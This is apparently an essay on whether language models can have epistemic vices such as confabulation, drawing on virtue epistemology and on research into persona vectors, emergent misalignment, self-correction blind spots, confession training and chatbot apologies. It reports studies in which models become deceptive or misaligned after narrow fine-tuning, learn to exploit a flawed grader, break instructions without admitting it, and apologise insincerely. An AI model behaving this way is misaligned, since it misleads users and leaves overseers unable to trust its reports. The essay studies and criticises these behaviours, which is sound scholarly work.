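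Izawa and colleagues traced six traits, including confabulation, evil and humour, in the same two models. In each model, three components of a single layer largely controlled all six. Those components mostly affect style, which suggests that a tendency to make things up is more than a gap in knowledge and has something in common with a tendency to joke. But confabulation was the only trait for which steering noticeably changed scores on a test of general knowledge, so it can't be purely a matter of style.

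The procedure has a weakness as evidence of character. The researchers find the vector by telling the model to make things up, and doing so on request doesn't show a disposition to do it otherwise. To show that the vector explains ordinary confabulation, someone would have to find the same activity when a model invents a court case without being asked to.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of such vectors in saved copies of the open model OLMo-3 7B. They studied evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, but not confabulation. Because a model fresh from pretraining doesn't follow instructions well, they described a person called Alex and had the model continue the story. Vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. The network could therefore represent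 nasty people long before it was trained to play an assistant. Post-training weakened some of the traits, mostly at the stage where the model learns from preferred and rejected answers.

Finding a vector for a vice in a model doesn't show that the model has the vice, just as a novelist's ability to write spiteful dialogue doesn't show that the novelist is spiteful. If a trait increased without anyone asking for it, and other traits increased with it, that would be better evidence of character.

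### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley found something of this kind by accident in 2025. He was fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. When he asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, its answer was no. He and his colleagues then found that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 such examples, gave violent recommendations and deceptive advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the faulty code alone wasn't responsible.

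Training on false answers can have similar effects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness, from mild errors such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Madrid to wild ones such as having it float in the Gulf of Mexico. When the training answers were about arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the wildest, while the model's general abilities barely changed. The researchers also measured eight persona vectors while the model answered neutral questions. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose most, and they rose more when the training answers were more wrong.

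After this training, the model stated wrong answers but still rated the true ones as more likely in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspected that this inconsistency caused the misalignment, so they taught the model false versions of 12 recent events in two ways. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Both taught the model to state the false version, but the story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events and generally left the model rating the false version as more likely to be true. Learning a mistake did less damage to the model's conduct than learning to say what it still represented as false, which is close to Aristotle's contrast between skill and virtue.

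Training a model on other kinds of bad conduct seems to make it less honest too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46% and raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 41%. Steering the model towards honesty cut that share to between 21% and 24%, depending on the method.

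These studies are the best evidence that one disposition can underlie several of an AI system's failures, because overconfidence rises with dishonesty on topics the training did not cover. But researchers produced the bad conduct on purpose, using data that no developer would knowingly use. The results show that a network can acquire something like a bad character, but they provide much less evidence about whether ordinary chatbots confabulate because of one.

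The change can also be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then removed the misalignment completely by training it on 200 harmless examples. Zagzebski thinks of a vice as the sort of quality we would mention when describing someone after her death, and we would hardly mention a trait that vanished after 200 examples. Cassam replies that we wouldn't mention some vices, such as long-windedness, either.

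### Whether a persona explains the spread

Much recent work attributes the spread of misalignment to a persona already in the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a small set of directions that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the network's activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45% of its answers misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for the sources of similar features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

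Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude instead, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They found that questions closer to the training examples in the network's internal representation drew more evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. They also found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one trained model to another. On this view, a model that has learned bad habits in one subject carries them into whatever resembles it. This makes a character unnecessary as an explanation but doesn't rule one out, since people's bad habits also show most in situations like the ones where they learned them.

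The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the reported rate depends on the model, the training data, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, and that a model that has merely lost ability can look misaligned. The removal experiment seems the strongest evidence for a persona, because it changed the outcome instead of only finding a correlation. But it shows only that the shared directions carry the effect, and calling them a persona is a further interpretation.

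### Traits that change with the prompt

A character trait should persist when someone rewords a question. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) cites studies in which small changes to a prompt altered a model's answers to personality questionnaires, and the traits a model reported bore little relation to its behavior. These findings are a good reason to distrust a model's description of its own character, but they are a weaker objection to evidence from its behavior, such as how often it declines to answer.

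*PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models have a stable personality under neutral conditions, averaged over five trials, and that it shifts when the prompt describes a new place or event. The shifts were generally smaller than in people, except in systems that act as agents, which were much less stable. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) defends the shifts on the grounds that people also behave differently in a negotiation and in small talk, and nobody concludes that they have no personality. This defence is reasonable when the situation calls for a different response, as when a patient teacher is brisk in an emergency, but it doesn't cover shifts caused by something as trivial as a missing comma.

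Some failures also seem limited to particular subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench but was too sure of its chart readings in Sánchez's test. Overconfidence about charts alone is not a general character trait. But Cassam allows that a person can be arrogant in some respects and humble in others, and that the arrogant attitude is still a vice. A failure limited to one subject could therefore count as an attitude or a way of thinking, if the model can have either.

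### The denial that models are thinkers

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a model's answer as a random walk in which each step goes from one token to a likely next one. Because they think nothing in this process aims at truth, they regard ungrounded content as the normal output, accurate only when probable words happen to match the facts or something outside the model constrains it. They also list seven stages of human judgement that they think language models lack or replace with something different, such as statistical inference in place of emotions, motives and goals. If the paper is right, no vice of the kind philosophers discuss could belong to the network, the conversation or the persona.

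The random walk is a correct description, but it leaves out too much to settle the matter. Someone writing an email also produces one word after another, and in principle we could assign a probability to each next word given the ones before, but this wouldn't tell us whether the writer was thinking. The answer depends on how the system arrives at the probabilities.

The evidence is against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that, from an algorithmic standpoint, nothing inside a model distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The activity of neurons that Gao and colleagues selected often indicated that an answer was false, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for familiar names helped determine whether it answered. These signals are unreliable, and a signal that correlates with falsehood doesn't amount to a judgement that something is false. But they are enough to make "ignored a sign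 of error" a meaningful description of some failures.

Their contrast with human inquiry is more persuasive. People's judgements meet resistance from the world, other people and institutions, which keeps their errors in check. A model whose parameters stay fixed can meet resistance within a conversation, but that resistance won't change how it handles the next one.

### Dispositions without an agent

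In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst defines virtues broadly as excellent dispositions, so even sharpness can be a knife's virtue. One option is to grant AI systems only "reliabilist" virtues, which are dispositions that regularly produce good results, such as true answers, and don't require an agent. The other is to treat agency as a matter of degree and ask whether a system can weigh reasons before it decides. Ohlhorst thinks some systems can do this in a rudimentary way, but that many existing ones lack what virtues based on good motives require.

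On the cautious option, a virtue is only a disposition to get things right, so a vice would be only a disposition to get things wrong. A blunt knife would then have a vice, as would a model that miscounts letters, and vices would be no different from defects. Adding the condition that a vice must concern how a system treats evidence would distinguish the two without requiring a motive. Habitual guessing would then count as a vice, but not having encountered a fact would not.

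Tabaczek's *Virtuous AI?* (2024) compares a thin definition of virtue with a full one, both from the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. On the thin definition, a virtue is a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, and it improves whatever has it. Repeated action creates the disposition, and an outside designer may set its goal. Tabaczek thinks an AI system could arguably satisfy this definition. Training on rewards builds dispositions by repetition, and it could produce a habit of bluffing in the same way as a good habit.

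On the full definition, knowledge rests on an intuitive grasp of first principles and on wisdom about ultimate causes, and moral virtue involves emotions that follow reason. Tabaczek considers it highly unlikely that a machine could have such virtues. But he notes that modern philosophers have added many traits to the classical list, including faults such as dogmatism and hubris, and suggests that AI might have some of them, though he doesn't say which. Closed-mindedness, as Battaly defines it, looks the easiest to ascribe to AI, because it can be an inability and needs no feeling.

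### Vices that belong to the raters

In the abstract of a talk at the AAP Conference, Humphreys suggests that the vice may instead lie in the preferences that training pools from many people. Humphreys asks whether these could produce "a kind of collective epistemic vice", but the abstract only raises the question, so an argument for this view has to come from another source.

Pooling raters' preferences could give a model a fault that no rater has. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a confident answer to a hedged one when they can't check either. A model that matched their preferences would sound confident 60% of the time. But training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so it could end up sounding confident nearly every time. The raters needn't be bad thinkers for this to happen, since each may have had only two minutes and no way to look anything up.

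It is hard to see the raters as the bearer of a vice, though, because they don't meet or decide anything together, and Tanesini holds that we can ascribe beliefs and intentions to loose collections of people only metaphorically. The raters help to explain how the fault arose, but the fault is in the model's dispositions, or in the decision to train a model that way.

### Vices that belong to the company

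Companies make decisions, and Tanesini argues that they can be literally arrogant. A company can have an attitude in her sense, such as a liking for risk, through its policies and the shared outlook of its executives. In some arrogant companies, the company's arrogance is the sum of its managers' arrogance. In others, modest managers inherit an arrogant structure, for example one where nobody is responsible for collecting the information that outsiders need to hold the company to account. Either way, the attitude is arrogant because it protects dominance the company has no right to.

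An AI company would be a fair candidate for epistemic vice if it knew its model presented guesses as fact, sold it as an expert and hid its error rates to protect its market position. Releasing a model that guesses is not enough. OpenAI published an article criticizing tests that reward guessing, with figures that made one of its own models look bad. A secretive company wouldn't do that, although one article can't show how a company behaves in general.

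Tanesini also mentions a fault that doesn't require arrogance, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls "inferential inertia". An institution has it when it fails to combine what its separate departments know. Suppose one team at a developer measures how often a model invents sources, while another chooses which version to release by accuracy alone. Even if everyone on both teams cares about the truth, the company chooses a version without using what it knows about invented sources.

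Meyer (2023), in *The epistemic vices of corporations*, collected the adjectives that employees used about their employers on the website Glassdoor, kept 71 that concern knowledge, and used a statistical method to group those that tend to occur together. The six resulting vices were incompetence, dishonesty, unreliability, fragmentation, ambiguity and complexity. He thinks only collectives can have the last two. He counts half of the six as more like a poor memory than like closed-mindedness, and he doesn't think every vice requires a bad motive, so a company whose filing system loses information has a vice to that extent.

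Meyer's category is wider than Cassam's, since Cassam would first ask whether the company deserved criticism for its filing system. It probably does deserve it, because it could buy a better one. The method also records employees' opinions of a company, which may not be accurate. A similar study of chatbot reviews would find many words like "stubborn", but it would measure users' impressions.

These accounts matter for the model as well as for its maker. A company has no feelings apart from those of its members, but Tanesini still ascribes attitudes to it, sometimes based on structures that none of its current managers chose. So a model's lack of feelings may not rule out its having attitudes, though a company, unlike a model, has members who can care about things.

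Even if the company that made a model is at fault, the model may have a vice too. A newspaper that pays for exciting stories and never checks them has a vice of its own, and some of its reporters will become careless by working there. Its printing press reproduces the same errors, but isn't careless. A language model is like the reporters in that its habit of guessing extends to new subjects and weakens when a prompt gives it a reason to guess less, but like the printing press, it can't decide to work differently tomorrow.

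## Whether a trained system can be criticised for its failings

A reporter who grows careless at a newspaper that never checks its stories deserves some criticism, even if the newspaper is mostly to blame. A language model can't resolve to do better, which may be enough to excuse it from blame. But it could still have a vice, because Cassam counts some traits as vices even in people who aren't to blame for them.

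### Blame, criticism and two kinds of responsibility

In *The Anatomy of Vice*, Cassam argues that someone can be blamed for a vice only if it does harm and they are responsible for having it. Every epistemic vice does harm because it obstructs knowledge, so the argument is about responsibility. People have acquisition responsibility for a trait if their own past choices gave it to them. They have revision responsibility if they could change the trait by their own efforts, however they acquired it. A man who absorbed his father's contempt for experts at six isn't responsible for acquiring it, but at forty, with a friend who keeps pointing it out, he may well be responsible for still having it.

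Zagzebski, following Aristotle, ties responsibility for a trait to how people acquire it. Becoming open-minded takes years of imitation and practice, so people deserve credit for it. Cassam thinks this account fails for vices, since arrogant people seldom had to work at becoming arrogant. He therefore bases blame for vices mostly on whether people can change them. Tanesini's *Blaming the intellectually vicious* explains the sort of control he has in mind. People can't drop a trait at will, but they can manage it indirectly, for instance by behaving differently until their attitudes change to match. Some people lack even this control because they don't know they are arrogant or don't care. Cassam thinks they can still be to blame if it is their own fault that they are like that.

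Criticism requires less than blame does. We can criticise someone for their arrogance without supposing that they could have avoided it or could stop now, as long as the arrogance shows what kind of thinker they are.

### The recruit in the Swat valley

Cassam tests this on Battaly's example of a young man in the Swat valley in Pakistan who is dogmatic largely because the Taliban indoctrinated him. The young man didn't choose to become dogmatic, and Cassam doubts that he can change the trait. He may be unable to recognise his dogmatism or see anything wrong with it, and even if he could, he might have no practical way to work on it while everyone around him encouraged it. If he can't change it, he isn't to blame for it.

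Cassam has two reasons for calling the recruit's dogmatism a vice and not a defect like blindness. First, dogmatism isn't permanent by nature. Other dogmatists can change, so the same vice can be blameworthy in them and blameless in him. Second, his dogmatism would reflect badly on him even if nobody could ever cure dogmatism, because it defines the kind of thinker he is. Cassam says, for example, that the recruit isn't "completely off the hook" for his attitude towards women just because his surroundings produced it.

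### A model that did not choose its training

A model is in much the same position as the recruit. It doesn't choose its training text, its raters or the tests its developers care about, so it can't be responsible for acquiring a habit of guessing. It may also fail to detect the habit, and the scoring used in training encouraged guessing much as the recruit's neighbours encourage dogmatism.

The comparison fails because the recruit and the assistant differ in both their pasts and their futures. Before the Taliban reached him, the recruit was a child who could have turned out differently, and indoctrination wronged him by closing off those possibilities. Post-training creates the assistant, so it is hard to say whom it wronged. We are reluctant to blame the recruit partly because we pity him, and in the assistant's case there is no one obvious to pity.

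Some philosophers think that being engineered is itself an excuse. They compare a designed machine to a covertly manipulated person and conclude that it couldn't be responsible even if it had all the capacities we usually require of a moral agent. Others reply that no mainstream theory of responsibility implies this. The reply seems at least partly right, because people don't choose their genes or upbringing either, and an origin outside one's control can't be a complete excuse unless it excuses everybody.

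The recruit might later leave the valley or meet someone who changes his mind, which is why Cassam can point to other dogmatists who have changed. There are no comparable examples for a model with fixed parameters, because other such models can't cure themselves either. That leaves Cassam's other reason for criticism, that a failing defines the kind of thinker someone is, and this applies to a model only if it is a thinker of some kind.

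### Whether retraining is like a drug

Models change when developers retrain them, but Cassam holds that revision responsibility requires people to change through their own cognitive efforts. In his view, change by drug therapy, such as controlling insomnia with pills, "doesn't count".

Steering is very like a drug, because it makes a network's answers more or less honest regardless of the reasons for honesty. Fine-tuning is a less clear case, because it works through examples of good answers, and people also acquire virtues by imitating good examples. A teacher who makes a pupil argue the other side every week isn't drugging him. But the pupil can come to see why the exercise is worth doing and continue it alone. The philosopher Angela Smith, whom Cassam cites, requires that a state be open in principle to revision through the creature's own rational reflection. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's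 parameters whether or not anything in the network represents why the new answers are better. Researchers, rather than GPT-4o itself, removed its misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples.

A correction in the middle of a conversation is a better candidate. If a model rereads its answer, notices that a case it cited may not exist, and withdraws the citation, then its own processing produced the correction, although the improvement may last no longer than the conversation. So it matters how well models can notice their own errors and act on them, the two abilities that Cassam doubted the recruit had.

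### Correcting an error without help

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, devised a way to tell errors that a model can't recognise from errors that it could correct but doesn't. Take a question with a wrong answer attached, such as that one plus one is three. Tsui put the wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and in the second case let the model go on writing from there. Nothing else differed. The measure is

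blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply / success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. The questions ranged from trivial to mathematical problems containing real mistakes made by language models. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

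Ignorance can't explain these errors, since the same model corrected the same mistake when a user made it. Firm resistance doesn't explain them either, because adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to post-training. In most datasets for training ordinary assistants, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "hold on", so few examples show an assistant catching its own mistake. In two datasets for training models that reason at length, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Retraining a model on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced its blind spot by 76%. The leading models now reason at length, so their blind spots are probably smaller.

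The result is weaker evidence of models' abilities than it first appears. Tsui planted most of these errors, and a model may easily spot a mistake that it would never have made. When Tsui used errors that models had made unprompted, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them in the user's message. Some of the errors they missed must have been beyond their abilities. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites earlier research with a similar conclusion, that a model's unaided self-correction is limited by how accurately it can assess its own knowledge.

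Still, a model that needs only the word "Wait" to correct itself is more like the man of forty with a candid friend than a patient on pills, because the man also needs only a nudge and does the rest himself. Unlike the model, though, he might remember the nudge next week.

### Reporting one's own lapses

A model could also notice a lapse and report it without correcting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. After answering, the model is instructed to write a "confession" in which it lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether the answer succeeded on each point, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower that reward.

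In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a number after each sentence, as if it had counted. The first sentence, labelled 12, has 11 words. The model wrote in its confession that it hadn't kept to the required lengths.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The total includes cases where it behaved well, so it hid or missed a larger share of its lapses. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved half the time and 22% if it misbehaved a fifth of the time. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a grader that the model could fool. The model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

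According to OpenAI, almost all the lapses that confessions missed occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. The recruit has the same difficulty, since people can't own up to a fault they can't see. Confession will therefore work worst on ordinary confabulation, where the model misjudges what it knows. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and the researchers called the work a small-scale proof of concept.

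People who admitted a failing only when they had nothing to lose wouldn't earn much moral credit, but they would have shown that they knew what they had done. That removes one excuse available to the recruit.

### Bias, eyesight and the responsibility problem

If models have so little power to revise themselves, the case for criticising them depends on the idea that a failing can still reflect badly on its bearer. Battaly identifies a difficulty with that idea, which she calls the responsibility problem. Cassam wants to exclude impairments such as poor eyesight from the vices, but he includes implicit biases, which are automatic and often unconscious associations, such as a tendency to link some racial group with violence. Battaly asks us to consider a woman who sincerely believes in equality but has such a bias.

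Suppose a person's bias doesn't reflect badly on her because it goes against everything she believes. Cassam holds that people are to blame only for what reflects badly on them, so he can't blame her for the bias, and it isn't a vice. If the bias does reflect badly on her, because it shapes how she thinks whatever she believes, then poor eyesight should reflect badly on people too, since it also shapes what they think whatever they believe. Cassam's account would then have to count poor eyesight as a vice.

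Tanesini answers that a person can be to blame for a failing that doesn't reflect badly on them. The woman's bias isn't part of who she is, but she can reduce its effects if she works at it, so she is to blame if she doesn't. Short-sighted people have no such control over their eyesight. Tanesini borrows from the philosopher David Shoemaker to define what is part of someone. A trait belongs to a person's deep self if it gives rise to, and fits with, their commitments (the evaluations they endorse) and their cares (the attitudes they identify with). Arrogance shapes what an arrogant man values, but short-sightedness doesn't usually shape what a person stands for. On this view, a vice is a trait that harms knowledge and for which its bearer is to blame, open to criticism, or both.

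Another response keeps Cassam's assumption but gives up the claim that implicit bias is a vice. It relies on Miranda Fricker's idea of no-fault responsibility, which covers things that happen through us without being our fault. The woman picked up her bias innocently, but she ought to own up to the judgements it produces, and she is at fault if she never tries to correct for it. Similarly, we would criticise a short-sighted driver for leaving his glasses at home, though not for being short-sighted.

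These answers give different results for a language model. A model might invent sources but condemn the practice if asked. If its statements count as commitments, its guessing conflicts with them, as the woman's bias conflicts with hers, and the guessing doesn't belong to the model's character. Tanesini could then call the guessing a vice only if the model had some control over it, and the model has such control at most within a conversation.

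What a model says about its commitments is weak evidence of them, since training produced those statements too. A pattern that persists when the context discourages it is better evidence. An assistant that still refuses harmful requests while playing Voldemort shows something like a commitment. Guessing seems less deeply rooted, because models guess less when a prompt penalises wrong answers. On any of these views, miscounting letters is a limit of perception rather than a vice.

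On the no-fault view, a tendency to invent sources isn't a vice in itself, but failing to check might be. A model that has a search tool and answers from memory could have checked but didn't. If it has no search tool, we should ask who is responsible for releasing it without one.

Some philosophers would drop the appeal to a deep self. Buckley argues in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility* that we neglect central aspects of how we hold people responsible if we require a failing to reveal something objectionable about a person's self. Dropping that requirement would remove one obstacle to criticising a model, the difficulty of locating its self, but there would still have to be something that can be held responsible.

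### What a charge of vice is for

Tanesini thinks her definition of vice has an "or" in it for a reason, because people do different things when they call someone arrogant. They may be holding him up as a warning to others, as Aesop did with the rooster who beat his rival, crowed about it from a high place, and drew the attention of an eagle. For a warning, it doesn't matter whether the rooster could have changed. They may instead be reproaching him and expecting an apology, a justification or better behaviour in return.

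It makes sense to warn a colleague that a chatbot is far too confident about charts, because the warning may save her from a mistake even though the chatbot can't help it. But a label on a medicine bottle also warns people without criticising the medicine. A warning of the kind Tanesini describes is also meant to discourage people from becoming like the one who has the vice. That is advice for thinkers, and developers might take it as advice about the next model.

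Reproach is harder to direct at a model. People respond to it partly through guilt. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, treats guilt as a mechanism for correcting errors and argues that socially useful robots will need a counterpart. On this account, blame from others prompts us to revise our picture of a situation in which we chose wrongly. A chatbot whose parameters stay fixed has no such mechanism that lasts beyond the conversation, so a user's reproach can lead to lasting improvement only if the company collects the complaint and acts on it.

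*Charging Others With Epistemic Vice* (Kidd, 2016) argues that, even among people, a charge of vice works only if critic and target agree to some degree, and that they are least likely to agree where people most want to make the charge. An arrogant person, for example, will reject the charge of arrogance. Many chatbots have the opposite problem, since they accept almost any charge.

### Chatbot apologies

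*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) gives examples of chatbots apologising for their failings. One user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, although nothing in the conversation showed that it had given the answer. In another example, Google's Gemini wrote a story about a surgeon, "a tall, lean man". When the user asked why it had assumed that the surgeon was a man, Gemini apologised for "a subconscious bias on my part". Battaly discusses this kind of bias, but Gemini had no evident way of knowing whether it had one.

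Magnus and his co-authors compare these replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. It has twelve features, including accepting responsibility, regretting the wrong unconditionally and undertaking not to do it again. At the other extreme is the recorded apology played to callers on hold. They argue that a chatbot's apology, however fluent and specific, belongs with the recording.

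Part of their argument is that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions. This is disputed, and they mention philosophers who think the most advanced models have something like beliefs. Another part holds even if chatbots do have beliefs. A chatbot often keeps nothing from a conversation after the user closes it, so it is in no position to promise to do better. If it does better next time, it isn't carrying out a decision it expressed in its apology. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified.

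Perhaps users could pretend that a chatbot's apology is real, as they arguably do with its statements. If a friend says to find Orion's belt and look up from there, you can find the right patch of sky without believing in a giant hunter. Similarly, you can learn about the world by treating a chatbot's output as testimony. Magnus and colleagues point out that pretending to receive an apology teaches you only about the pretence. They allow that a chatbot's apologies would carry information if it apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none. OpenAI's confessions already go some way towards this, because their content depends on whether the model broke its instructions. They are more useful because they are plain reports, with no show of remorse.

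### Excusing the maker

An apology from Copilot also takes the place of one from Microsoft. If a wrong answer really had cost the user $130, only the company could have refunded him. Magnus and colleagues think designers should make clear who is responsible for a chatbot's failures, and that encouraging users to treat it as able to apologise works against this. Calling a chatbot arrogant might also obscure who is responsible, since a company would probably rather hear that its chatbot has a difficult personality than that it sells a product which presents guesses as facts.

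Criticising a system needn't reduce the criticism of the people responsible for it. Calling the recruit in the Swat valley dogmatic doesn't excuse the Taliban, because his dogmatism is one of the things we hold against them. Porter uses the idea of delegation to trace responsibility for unforeseen harms from autonomous systems back to the human principals. On that approach, describing a system's bad habits precisely could strengthen the complaint against the people who deployed it.

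A vice explanation traces an error to a particular thinker, and when the supposed thinker is a product, people may not go on to ask who made it. "Defect" may be a better word in this respect, since people who hear about defective brakes ask who made the car. "Hallucination" is worse, because it sounds like an illness that nobody caused. People can also put too much blame on the developer. In the *Varghese* affair, the fact that ChatGPT invented a case didn't excuse the lawyers who relied on it.

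### Vices that a technology encourages

Talk of vice can also be useful when it doesn't ascribe any vice to a machine. In *The dark side of technomoral life*, Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026) complain that the ethics of AI relies on a narrow set of concepts, such as autonomy, justice and fairness, and dwells on the positive side of moral life. They call the second habit "bright siding". They say writers ask how technology might help people to flourish but pay too little attention to how it might corrupt them. An earlier version of the argument, *A Vice Framework for AI* (Chubb, Forstenzer and Kidd, 2023), warned that this neglect could lead people to create corrupting systems by accident.

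The idea of corruption comes from the study of institutions. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (2021), by the same three philosophers, examines the worry that some academic processes and structures distort how researchers think, and even their characters. The 2026 paper also draws on universities. On this approach, it doesn't matter whether a chatbot has a character, because the characters at risk are its users'.

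Suppose a historian gets into the habit of citing articles after reading only a chatbot's summaries of them, because she is busy and the summaries always sound confident. She is becoming careless, whether or not the chatbot is. Unlike the chatbot, she can notice the habit and break it by her own efforts, so she can be blamed for keeping it. Her university may also deserve some blame if it counts her publications without checking whether she has read what she cites.
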